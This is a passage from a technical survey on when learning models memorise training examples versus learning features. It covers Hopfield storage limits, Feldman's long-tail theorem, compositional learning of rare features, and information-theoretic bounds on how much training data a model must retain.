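$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{Tk}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\,f_{li}f_{lj} = \frac{T}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{N}f_{li}f_{lj}$$

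to the weight. The products of two different features have random signs and mostly cancel. What remains is $T/n$ times the weights of a Hopfield network that stores the $n$ features as its patterns. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any update, so the features obey the usual storage limit, $n \approx 0.138N$. If there are more features than that, no amount of data will make them fixed points.

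The number of active features, $k$, cancels because an example with more features gives the network evidence about more of them, but less evidence about each. The sign operation makes this cancellation only approximate. For $k = 3$, the squared match between an example and one of its features is 1/4, so the total over its features is 0.75. The total is about 0.68 for $k = 7$ and approaches $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ for large $k$. Going from three features per example to all of them weakens the evidence by only about 15%. In the simulations by Kalaj and colleagues, the dataset size at which features became fixed points depended weakly on $k$, if at all.

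Negri and colleagues calculated this size for dense examples with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random systems. Solving their equations numerically gives the following thresholds.

| $n/N$ | Examples needed per feature, $T/n$ | Features if $N = 32{,}000$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 320 | 3,100 |
| 0.03 | 12.3 | 960 | 11,800 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 1,600 | 26,000 |
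| 0.10 | 41 | 3,200 | 130,000 |
| above 0.138 | never | above 4,416 | never |

The reason $T/n$ rises is that two kinds of noise compete for the same margin. When the network starts at a feature, the sum for neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{T}{n}\left[f_{li} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}\right)\right]$$

if one leaves out a smaller term. The first error is interference from the other stored features, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second comes from features that happened to occur together in the training set, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. When $n$ is close to $0.138N$, interference uses up almost all the noise that the network can tolerate, so chance co-occurrences must be averaged out over a very large dataset.

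### How many features the network can mix

For a new example to be a fixed point, the network must preserve a mixture of $k$ features. Each feature in the mixture brings its own interference of order $\sqrt{n/N}$. These errors have random signs, so $k$ of them add up to order

$$\sqrt{k} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{kn}{N}}.$$

This must stay small compared with the narrowest majority, which is one vote when $k$ is odd, so the product $kn$ can't grow faster than $N$. If $k$ stays fixed, $n$ can grow in proportion to $N$, but if every example contains every feature, $k = n$ and $n$ can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. A network with four times as many neurons can therefore handle about four times as many features in the sparse case but only about twice as many in the dense case.

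Kalaj and colleagues confirmed both growth rates by finding the largest $n$ at which new examples had a match above 0.9. The argument is somewhat pessimistic for large $k$, because most neurons then have majorities of around $\sqrt{k}$ votes rather than one. But a few wrong neurons can cause errors in others in later updates.

We can also roughly estimate the constant for $k = 3$. A mixture has an overlap of only 1/2 with each of its features, so a neuron on which two features agree and the third disagrees receives about half the signal it would if the network held a single feature. It can tolerate about half as much noise, and so about a quarter as many features, or roughly $0.035N$. For $N = 32{,}000$, that is about 1,100 features, compared with 4,416 for recovering features one at a time.

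Mixtures of more features also need more training examples. The chance co-occurrences described above add up across the mixture to a term of order $\sqrt{kn/T}$, so $T$ has to grow with $k$. Kalaj and colleagues instead give $\sqrt{k^3/(nT)}$, which is the same in the dense case but vanishes for sparse examples in large networks. This seems too small, because two features occur together in about $Tk^2/n^2$ examples. With random signs, the sum over those examples should be about the square root of their number, $\sqrt{T}\,k/n$, but the calculation in their appendix uses $\sqrt{T}\,k^2/n^2$. The larger term also fits their simulations better, since the new examples needed larger datasets to become fixed points as $k$ increased.

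Their full calculation, which doesn't depend on this estimate, predicted the simulated transitions well for mixtures of three, five and seven features. This surprised the researchers, because the calculation assumes dense training examples and the simulated ones were sparse. They suspect that a more general theorem would cover both cases.

Although the model is solvable, the calculations aren't fully exact because they assume replica symmetry, which means roughly that the network's states have a simple statistical structure. Negri and colleagues checked this assumption for the storage of examples and found a slightly negative entropy, which is impossible for neurons with two values. The correction needed is known to be small in the ordinary Hopfield network and seems to be smaller here. In their simulations with 2,000 neurons, storage failed at somewhat larger datasets than predicted, but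 the gap shrank as $N$ increased.

### Why the toy autoencoder may follow a different rule

The toy autoencoder seemed to switch from storing examples to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times, which would make the required dataset proportional to $1/p$. In the Hopfield network, the required dataset is proportional to $n$ when $n/N$ is fixed. Since $n = k/p$, the two rules differ only if $k$ changes. With $n = 0.01N$, a feature needs about $10k$ appearances, which is 30 when examples have three features and 70 when they have seven.

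The Hopfield result therefore favours the rule based on the number of features, $T \propto n$, over the one based on recurrence, which is a reason to do the extra run proposed in the last section. However, the two models differ in ways that could matter.

Henighan and colleagues also gave every example the same length, so their features become weaker as $k$ increases too. Differences in scaling therefore don't explain the disagreement. A more important difference is that their network receives each feature as a separate coordinate, and one appearance is enough to show that the coordinate exists, however weak it is. The Hebbian rule uses only how often pairs of neurons agree, so it treats a frequent but weak feature the same as a rare but strong one if both contribute equally to that agreement.

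The coefficients also have random signs in the Hopfield model, so the products of different features can cancel, whereas active features in the toy autoencoder are always positive. The autoencoder has only two hidden dimensions, so it can learn only about five of its 10,000 features. The Hopfield network learns either all its features or none, because they are equally common. It also has no training objective that could favour examples over features.

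Other learning rules change how much the network can store. D'Amico and colleagues trained the weights so that each neuron's value could be predicted from the others. This training starts out similar to the Hebbian rule but later concentrates on the neurons that are closest to being wrong. On small datasets of random examples, the trained networks had larger basins of attraction (the regions from which a network returns to a stored pattern) than networks using classical Hopfield rules. On several kinds of larger dataset, including images of digits and examples made from hidden features, the networks developed fixed points related to new examples.

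*Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024) describes another learning rule. It lets a network retrieve more than $N$ examples made from hidden features, although $N$ is a strict limit for unrelated examples. It also makes the features easier to retrieve. Shared features make examples harder to store under the Hebbian rule, but the Daydreaming rule seems to benefit from them. The Hebbian rule is therefore at least partly why examples are lost before features appear, and a trained network need not have a wide gap between the two events.

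Greater storage capacity doesn't guarantee generalisation. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network that learns to link cues to target patterns and has exponentially growing capacity. The network recalled stored cues well, but handled new cues from the same regions of the data only modestly well.

The effect of network size may not carry over to trained generative models either. In the table above, a larger Hopfield network needs fewer examples to learn the same number of features, since a larger $N$ lowers $n/N$. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger generative models needed more data before they generalised. One possible reason is that extra neurons in this Hopfield model also reveal more of each example, whereas a larger generative model usually gets more parameters but no extra information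 about the data.

### Separate transitions in a linear generative model

Generalisation need not depend on finding the hidden features. The Hopfield model suggests that it does, because new examples become fixed points only after the features do. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) shows otherwise, using a model simple enough to separate three things: whether the output copies training examples, whether the output depends on which examples were in the training set, and whether the model has found the data's main hidden factor.

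Their data are random vectors in $d$ dimensions. Every direction has variance 1, except for one hidden direction $u$, which has variance $1 + \beta$. This direction plays the role of a feature, and $\beta$ measures how strongly it stands out. The generative model estimates the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from $T$ examples, which records how the coordinates vary together. It then turns random noise $z$ into a new vector,

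$$\tilde{x} = \hat\Sigma^{1/2}z.$$

Adding a constant $\sigma^2$ to the estimated variance in every direction makes the output less dependent on the training set.

To measure memorisation, Maillard and Goldt found the training example most similar to each output and averaged that similarity over many outputs. It is 1 if there is only one training example and no added variance. When $d$ is much larger than $T$ and $T$ is itself large, the similarity is about

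$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{T(1 + \sigma^2)}}.$$

Without added variance, this gives about 0.3 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000. Memorisation in this sense has therefore mostly disappeared before the number of examples gets close to the number of dimensions.

Each output of the linear model is a random blend of all $T$ training examples, so when $T$ is large, even the largest contribution is a small part of the whole. A Hopfield network can recall a number of examples proportional to $N$ because its sign operation removes small errors at each update, but a linear model has no such operation. Low similarity to any one example is weak evidence of generalisation here, because if there are fewer examples than dimensions and no added variance, every output still lies within the space that the training examples span.

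Maillard and Goldt therefore used a second measure, which they call convergence. They fitted two models to separate datasets, gave both the same noise and compared their outputs. If the outputs are the same, they can't depend on details of either dataset. This similarity rises smoothly when $T$ is of the same order as $d$. A third measure compares the main direction that each model has found in its data. When the two directions agree, the models have recovered the hidden factor. This begins abruptly at

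$$\frac{T}{d} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

Their formulas give the following values for large $d$ and no added variance.

| $T/d$ | Similarity of outputs | Agreement on a strong factor, $\beta = 4$ | Agreement on a weak factor, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With $T = 3d$ and a weak factor, the models produce similar outputs without copying examples, but they have learned nothing reliable about the one structured direction in the data. That direction barely affects how similar their outputs are, because it is only one of $d$ directions. Maillard and Goldt connect this to two ways of comparing the learned and true distributions. Convergence controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here adds up errors over all directions, while recovery of the factor controls the error in the worst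 direction. They also found a separate, abrupt transition in images from diffusion models, after correcting for the large differences in strength between coarse and fine patterns in photographs.

The model has no sparse features, but it suggests how rarity might matter when a feature has to stand out from background noise. A feature that appears with frequency $p$, squared strength $a^2$ and a random sign adds variance $pa^2$ in its direction. Putting $\beta = pa^2$ into the threshold gives

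$$T = \frac{d}{p^2a^4}.$$

Making the feature ten times rarer at the same strength would then require a hundred times as many examples, compared with ten times as many under the recurrence rule for the toy autoencoder. The hundredfold figure goes beyond what Maillard and Goldt proved, because their result assumes Gaussian data and rare features do not follow a Gaussian distribution. A method that uses more than the covariance might find a rare, strong feature with far fewer examples.

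## Does accurate learning require memorising rare examples?

Most of the models discussed so far give every feature the same frequency, but real datasets usually contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Feldman argues that the most accurate learner on such data has to memorise rare examples, including many that will never help it.

### The cost of getting a singleton wrong

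In Feldman's model, the data are a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. All examples in a subpopulation have the same label. Feldman draws each subpopulation's frequency at random from a list and rescales the frequencies to add up to one. The learner doesn't know how frequent any particular subpopulation is.

In a training set of $T$ examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If a model gets one of these singletons wrong, it will also get future examples from the same subpopulation wrong, so the mistake costs as much as that subpopulation is frequent. The learner can't observe this frequency, but its expected value follows from Bayes' rule. A subpopulation with frequency $f$ appears exactly once with probability $Tf(1-f)^{T-1}$. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability, and then averaging, gives

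$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f^2(1-f)^{T-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(1-f)^{T-1}\right]}.$$

This is the coefficient in Feldman's theorem. If $M$ is the expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong, then

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 M.$$

The lowest possible error is above zero because no learner can be sure of the labels of subpopulations missing from its training set. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. The best strategy is to fit every training example and guess the most likely label everywhere else. A learner can do this without knowing the list of frequencies.

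Fitting a singleton requires memorising it only if the other examples don't reveal its label. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and no other clues, so a model that hasn't seen the example is right 10% of the time. If the memorisation score can't exceed 0.5, the model is right at most 60% of the time after training on the example. The theorem implies that the remaining 40% error on the example raises the model's error on new data.

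### Singletons that recur and singletons that don't

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 examples. Half of the data come from 500 moderately rare subpopulations, each with frequency 1/1,000, and half from 500,000 extremely rare ones, each with frequency 1/1,000,000. Feldman discusses this case in general terms. The training set will contain about 184 singletons from the moderately rare group and about 500 from the extremely rare group, so a singleton has a 27% chance of being moderately rare. This makes $\tau_1$ about 0.00027.

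Getting all of these singletons wrong would add about 18 percentage points to the error, nearly all of it from the 184 moderately rare ones. Ignoring the other 500 would add 0.05 points, but the learner can't tell which ones they are, because a single example doesn't show how often its subpopulation will recur. It therefore has to memorise all the singletons to be sure of keeping the useful ones.

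If 25 common subpopulations, each with frequency 1/50, replace the 500 moderately rare ones, each common subpopulation appears about 20 times in training and almost never just once.

| | With moderately rare subpopulations | With common ones instead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected singletons | 684 | 500 |
| Chance that a singleton is extremely rare | 73% | almost 100% |
| $\tau_1$ | 0.00027 | 0.000001 |
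| Added error if the model gets all singletons wrong | 18 points | 0.05 points |

In the second case, half of the training examples are singletons, but memorising them has almost no benefit. The benefit depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/T$, which are rare enough to appear once in training and common enough to appear again later. Feldman proves that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5T)$ times the share of the data with frequencies between $1/(3T)$ and $2/T$. If the frequencies have a wide gap around $1/T$, $\tau_1$ is negligible.

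Long-tailed distributions have no such gap. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least $0.47/T$ to its error. With ten classes, a model that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of 15%.

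Feldman also calculated the cost of limiting the memorisation score to 0.5, again with Zipf's law and ten classes.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Having five times as many subpopulations has about the same effect as having a fifth of the data. In these cases, the benefit of memorisation depends mostly on the number of examples per subpopulation. This resembles the ratio $T/n$ that determined when the toy autoencoder stored repeated examples. A lower ratio made storage less demanding relative to learning features in the autoencoder, whereas here it makes storage more useful for predicting new data.

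Accuracy can also fall more for some groups than for others. If the first two rows describe two groups of people in one dataset of 60,000, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that restrict how much any one example can change the model, imposes this kind of limit.

The argument also applies when some training labels are wrong. The learner has no better information about a singleton than its given label, so fitting even a mislabelled one is worthwhile if that label seemed more likely to be right than any other. If the subpopulation has many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorising the wrong one can only reduce accuracy.

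### What the theory leaves out

A real photograph never recurs exactly, so memorising its label is useful only if the model gives the same label to similar photographs. Feldman calls this coupling, and in his analysis the error added by an unfitted singleton is proportional to the coupling's strength. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if the subpopulations form well-separated clusters. For linear classifiers, Feldman proves strong coupling when the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In his example with randomly placed clusters, this requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $T^2$. He expects neural networks to behave similarly but doesn't prove it.

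The theory also puts no limit on a network's capacity. It gives the value of storing a singleton but doesn't determine whether a network of a given width can store it, or what the network would lose by doing so.

The theory's most important limitation for sparse features is its assumption that each example belongs to exactly one subpopulation. If we treat every combination of features as its own subpopulation, a particular set of ten active features in the toy autoencoder's data has a frequency of about $5 \times 10^{-35}$. No such combination will ever recur, so $\tau_1$ is practically zero and there is no reason to memorise anything. This fits the poor performance of the networks that stored whole examples. But each feature in the combination has a frequency of 0.001 and will recur often. Treating the example as a unit therefore overlooks the individual features, which are worth storing.

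### A rare group on the wrong side

In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) modelled Feldman's idea so that they could compare specific classifiers. Their motivating example is film reviews. Most negative reviews contain mainly negative phrases, but a few praise a film's promise at length before condemning it. A classifier that counts positive and negative phrases will mistake these for positive reviews.

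In one model, the data form three round clusters whose centres lie on a line. Positive examples are centred at $\mu$. Most negative examples are centred at $-\mu$, but a share $r$ of them is centred at $3\mu$, on the far side of the positive cluster. No straight boundary can separate the classes, so a linear classifier has an error of at least about $r/2$, however far apart the clusters are and however many dimensions the data have. A mixture classifier, which allows the negative class two clusters, can get arbitrarily close to zero error as the clusters move apart.

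With $r = 0.1$ and $\mu$ at a distance of two standard deviations from the origin, the formulas give an error of about 8% for the linear classifier and at most 3.4% for the mixture classifier. At four standard deviations, the errors are about 5% and 0.005%. These values exclude the error from estimating $\mu$ from a finite sample. The difference between the classifiers shrinks to zero as the rare group disappears.

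Bolatov and colleagues take this to confirm that a learner must fit rare examples. It shows that the model must be able to represent the rare group, but the mixture classifier doesn't memorise rare examples. It is given the rare cluster's location, $3\mu$, and its frequency, so it only has to estimate $\mu$, which it could do from positive examples alone. When rare examples are made scarcer in training but the test data are unchanged, the classifier's theoretical advantage persists until only about one in $8 \times 10^{13}$ negative training examples is rare. At that frequency, no realistic training set would contain even one rare example to memorise.

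The researchers also tested the idea on 6,920 sentences from real film reviews. They compared two versions of DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters. They trained every layer of one version and only the final linear layer of the other. They then removed the training examples with the highest estimated memorisation scores and retrained both. The linear version always had a higher error, and the gap narrowed slightly as they removed more examples. This narrowing was predicted, but the two versions differ in much more than their ability to memorise. After enough removals, both versions got much worse, probably because the removed examples included typical reviews as well.

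*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which an image classifier was trained with and without a penalty designed to stop memorisation. The training data came from ImageNet-LT, a photograph dataset with some classes deliberately undersampled. With the penalty, the classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy, but not always. This supports the idea that memorisation matters most where data are scarce, but 80 images is far more than a single rare example. Either these classes contain many small subpopulations, or a penalty that strong also prevents the network from learning features that a few dozen images share.

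Memorising rare examples isn't always necessary for accuracy, even when a model can do it without harm. Bolatov and colleagues point out that many theories of harmless overfitting model each class as a single subpopulation with random label errors. In those settings, a method that ignores the unusual examples can do as well as one that fits them.

### Isolating a rare feature

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, allow examples to contain several features. As in the toy autoencoder, each feature is a separate coordinate and appears independently of the others. But its frequency $p_i$ now depends on its rank, falling in proportion to $1/i^{a}$ in the main case. An active feature has the value $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum:

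$$y = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \text{noise}.$$

The learner has to find the weights $\beta_i$. There are more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Of these, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If there is no noise, this solution fits every training example perfectly.

Suppose all active features equal $+1$. A photo with only a dog has value 3, and one with a dog and snow has value 5, so the dog contributes 3 and the snow 2. One photo with a dog and a heron has value 10, so the heron contributes 7. Another with snow and a lighthouse has value 6, so the lighthouse contributes 4. The model can now predict 11 for a photo with a heron and a lighthouse, although each appeared in only one earlier photo and the two never appeared together.

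This works because each rare feature appeared with features whose weights the model had already learned. Suppose the heron and the lighthouse had appeared only together, in one photo with a dog and a value of 14. The training data would determine that the two contribute 11 in total, but not how much each contributes. The solution with the smallest weights gives them 5.5 each. The model would then predict 7.5 instead of 9 for a photo with a heron and snow, even though it still fits its training data perfectly. The dog and the beach in the stored photographs had the same problem, but here it affects only rare features that occur together.

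Zhou and colleagues prove that such collisions are uncommon when the tail is light enough. They call a feature common if it is expected to appear in training at least on the order of $(\ln n)^2$ times. Let $P$ be the average number of rare features in an example. At least about a fraction $1 - P$ of the examples contain no rare feature, and these examples determine the weights of the common features. A fraction of about $P(1-P)$ or more contain exactly one rare feature, which the model can then isolate. At most order $TP^2$ of the rare features appear only alongside other rare features.

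Their linear experiment, with 1,000 training examples and 10,000 features, shows how much depends on the tail of rare features. The researchers scaled the feature frequencies to add up to five, capped each one at 1, and counted a feature as rare if its expected number of appearances was below ten. The shares below depend on these settings.

| Exponent $a$ | Rare features per example, $P$ | No rare feature | Exactly one | Two or more |
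|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 84% | 15% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 96% | 4% | 0.07% |

Every row has the same number of features, but the cap reduces the average number active per example from about 5 with an exponent of 1 to about 3 with an exponent of 2 and 1.8 with an exponent of 3. $P$ falls because a higher exponent gives the rare features a smaller share of the total frequency, not because of the cap, which affects only the most common feature. With an exponent of 1, most examples contain several rare features, and the proof no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues found higher errors there, both on ordinary test data and on unusual combinations. A rare feature is therefore easy to isolate only if rare features are also uncommon as a group.

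For exponents above 1 and no noise, the expected squared error on new data is at most of order

$$k\left(\frac{(\ln n)^2}{Tk}\right)^{1 - 1/a}.$$

With an exponent of 2 and everything else fixed, this bound falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The same bound holds if every test example must contain a chosen set of rare features, provided the model was able to isolate them. This is true even if those features would almost never occur together in training.

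Noise makes single appearances less reliable. If the heron photo's recorded value were 10.5 instead of 10, the model would give the heron a weight of 7.5 and repeat that error in every new photo of a heron. In a revised version that corrects minor errors in the proofs, Zhou and colleagues show that the squared error in a rare feature's weight is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \ln n}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $R$ is the number of training examples that contain the feature. This result needs an exponent above 2 and a tail light enough that no training example is likely to contain two rare features.

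### Adding digits

To test the idea in neural networks, Zhou and colleagues built a task from MNIST's handwritten digits in which the network has to predict the sum of three digit images. They made some digits much rarer than others. The full training set of 40,000 three-digit groups contained 77,435 zeros, 955 eights and 774 nines. They trained each network on 32,000 groups and varied the number of nines from 100 to 550. Each test example combined a new image of a nine with two digits from zero to four.

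Three of the designs passed each image separately through ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. One added the three outputs, one combined the three sets of internal features with a linear layer, and one combined them with a two-layer network. A fourth design gave a single ResNet-18 all three images, stacked like the colour channels of a photograph. The first three designs had mean squared errors of roughly 0.5 to 2.25, which fell as the number of nines increased. The stacked design had errors of roughly 10 to 18. For comparison, always answering 13, the average sum in the test set, would give an error of about 4.

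The researchers say that most of the number combinations in the test set were probably absent from training. That seems too strong if we ignore the order of the digits. With 550 nines and random grouping, an average of 13 of the 15 possible pairs of digits from zero to four should appear with a nine at least once. The test images of nines were also new, so the networks must have learned something about the shape of a nine from a few hundred examples. The results are good evidence that separate processing helps with rare digits, but weaker evidence that memorised examples are responsible.

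Their second experiment, a cleaner test, used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. One image of each character appeared exactly once in training, alongside ordinary digits. Each test example combined two of those ten images with a digit from 0 to 4, a combination that never occurred in training. They trained each network both without weight decay and with a strong weight decay of 0.5, meant to prevent memorisation.

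| Design | Test error, no weight decay | Test error, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate, linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate, two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Stacked | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the three separate designs were typically off by about 0.4 after seeing each character once. The stacked design fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse than always answering 11, which would give an error of about 16.7. Memorising the training set was therefore not enough, and the network also had to process the images in a way that let it reuse what it had stored about one of them.

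The effect of weight decay is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues label the regularised networks as not memorising because their training errors were higher, between 0.02 and 0.05 for the separate designs. But ten characters hardly affect an average over 40,000 examples. If a network misjudged all ten by 5, its average training error would rise by only 0.006. The test errors are more informative. Even the worst of the regularised separate designs had a test error of 2.87, far below 16.7, so these networks must have retained much of what they learned about the ten characters, although weight decay made it less accurate.

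The experiments share a limitation with the linear theory. In the theory, each feature is its own coordinate, and the successful networks receive each digit as its own image, so the designers have already separated the features. The stacked network had the same information but had to learn that separation itself, and it failed.

### Memorised example or learned feature?

The heron's weight counts as memorised under Feldman's definition, because a model trained without the heron photo gives the heron a weight of zero and predicts 3 for that photo instead of 10. Zhou and colleagues measured something similar for their images of nines by comparing a network's error on a group of three with and without that group in its training data. The difference averaged 2.4, with a maximum of 80. A network would make an error of about 80 by reading a nine as a zero, so the nines in that group probably looked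 unlike the others.

The same weight is also a generalising feature, because the model uses it correctly in photos that don't otherwise resemble the original. A data-point feature in the toy autoencoder, by contrast, reproduces the stored example's other features. Both would get a high memorisation score for a singleton, since both depend on one training example. The score measures where the information came from, but the two behave differently only when the feature appears with features it wasn't stored with.

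It therefore seems right to call this both memorisation and learning from one example. Only the noise is memorisation in the unfavourable sense. A model that sees a heron once can't separate the heron's true contribution from an error in the recorded value, so it stores their sum. Through composition, both then affect its prediction for every new photo with a heron. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to appear with something misleading.

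The Omniglot experiment doesn't show how general the learned feature is. The test used the same ten images as the training set, so the network only had to recognise those images in new combinations. Omniglot contains drawings of each character by several people, so a stricter test could easily use new drawings of the same characters. If the network also gave these the right values, it would have learned each character from one example; if not, it would have stored only a particular image that it could combine with others.

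## How much of each example must, or can, a model retain?

The networks that learned Omniglot characters from single images had to keep some information about those images, but their test errors don't show how much. Feldman's argument about singletons concerns only the label. Specifying one of ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, while even a small black-and-white image has hundreds of pixels. Later work examines how much of the input a model must keep to be accurate, and how much it can keep. Both amounts depend on $d$, the number of coordinates in each input. If each coordinate is a property that an example can have or lack, $d$ is a rough count of features.

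### Measuring what a model retains

Suppose an observer knows the exact process that generates the data but hasn't seen the training set. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the trained model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the training set. With $D$ for the training set, $M$ for the model and $Q$ for the process, it is

$$I(D; M \mid Q) = H(D \mid Q) - H(D \mid M, Q).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If the training set is a list of 12 fair coin flips and the model reveals five of them, the entropy falls from 12 bits to 7, so the mutual information is 5 bits.

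General patterns add nothing to this total because the observer already knows them. The process $Q$ plays the same role as the reference model in Morris and colleagues' measure. A learner that also knew $Q$ could ignore the training set and write down the best possible classifier, which would retain zero bits. Memorisation in this sense arises because the learner has to learn the process from examples.

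### Why a learner keeps irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a model sometimes has to retain a very large amount of information about its training examples. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ zeros and ones from one of many subpopulations. All members of a subpopulation share the same values on a few fixed coordinates, and each member's other coordinates are set by separate coin flips. The learner sees strings labelled with their subpopulations and then has to label new ones.

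Here is a small case with $d = 12$, in which the subpopulation fixes coordinates 2, 5 and 9.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed values (hidden) | | 0 | | | 0 | | | | 1 | | | |
| New member | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

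A learner that knew the fixed coordinates would need to store only three values and their positions. But a single training string doesn't show which coordinates are fixed, because it fits all 220 ways of choosing three coordinates out of twelve equally well. The best strategy is therefore to compare whole strings. The new member matches the training string at eight coordinates, three because they are fixed and five by chance. On average, a new member matches at 7.5 coordinates and an unrelated string at 6.

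This difference is too small to be reliable with 12 coordinates, but longer strings make it clear. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a subpopulation fixes a given coordinate. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.17$, a new member matches at about 585 coordinates on average, compared with 500 for an unrelated string, a gap of more than five standard deviations. If the learner keeps only 250 coordinates to save space, the gap shrinks to 2.7 standard deviations. Among 315 unrelated strings, about one would then match as well as a typical member.

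The proof makes this loss precise. Suppose the model has to pick the right one of $s$ singletons, which takes about $\log_2 s$ bits of information. Two members of a subpopulation agree at each coordinate with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, so a stored string is only a weak guide to a new one. Of whatever the model retains about the stored string, at most a share $\rho^2$ is information about the new member. The model therefore has to retain at least about $(\log_2 s)/\rho^2$ bits per singleton. Brown and colleagues choose $\rho$ so that comparing whole strings only just works, which makes $\rho^2$ about $(2\ln s)/d$. Substituting this gives

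$$\frac{\log_2 s}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{d}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,d.$$

If there are as many equally common subpopulations as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. For any learner close enough to the best possible accuracy, the total is then

$$I(D; M \mid Q) \geq c\,Td,$$

where $c$ is a constant. This proof can't give a value of $c$ above about 0.27. The fixed coordinates account for only about $\rho d$ bits of each string, and $\rho$ shrinks as $d$ grows, so most of the information that the model must retain is irrelevant to the task.

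The bound depends on how many subpopulations the model must distinguish. Recognising new members of a single subpopulation takes only on the order of $d/\log s$ bits, because an occasional false match does little harm. With $s$ alternatives, each comparison must be reliable enough that no wrong subpopulation happens to match best.

Brown and colleagues suspect that the factor of 0.72 could rise to 1, so that the model would have to retain singletons almost whole. They prove such a result for a second task, meant to resemble language modelling. Each subpopulation has a random reference string. An example contains that string up to a random point, and the model has to predict the next symbol. A test example could stop at any position, so the model can't safely drop any symbol. If each symbol in an example has a 10% chance of being wrong, a single copy doesn't show which symbols are errors,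 so the model has to keep the errors too. For a learner close to the best accuracy, about 47% of the retained bits then describe errors in the copy instead of the reference string.

These bounds also set a minimum model size, since a model can't hold more information than its length in bits. Compressing a model too far, or training it with strong differential privacy, must therefore reduce its accuracy on these tasks.

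### What trained models kept

Mutual information doesn't show whether anyone could recover the retained details in practice. Brown and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with $T = 500$, $d = 1{,}000$, 500 subpopulations and $\rho \approx 0.17$. They trained two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. They then tried to recover singletons using only the classifiers' outputs and the singletons' labels.

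The better of two simple methods recovered every bit from the logistic regression and 97.7% of bits from the network, compared with 50% for guessing. About 83% of these bits were random and had no bearing on the label. Both classifiers got about 37% or 38% of test strings wrong, mainly because about that many came from subpopulations missing from the training set. The error on new strings from singleton subpopulations was only 2.7% for logistic regression and 6.0% for the network.

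The logistic regression had 1,000 weights for each label, one per coordinate, so it could keep a copy of a singleton in the weights for that singleton's label. The network stored singletons before it could use them to classify new strings. In one run, after about 750 training steps, the researchers could already recover almost 90% of the singletons' bits, although the network still misclassified almost all new strings from singleton subpopulations.

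Both classifiers probably kept more than they needed. With $\rho = 0.17$ and 184 singletons, the calculation above gives a requirement of only about 260 bits per string, compared with 720 in the hardest case. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can store nearly whole examples, but not that this was necessary for accuracy.

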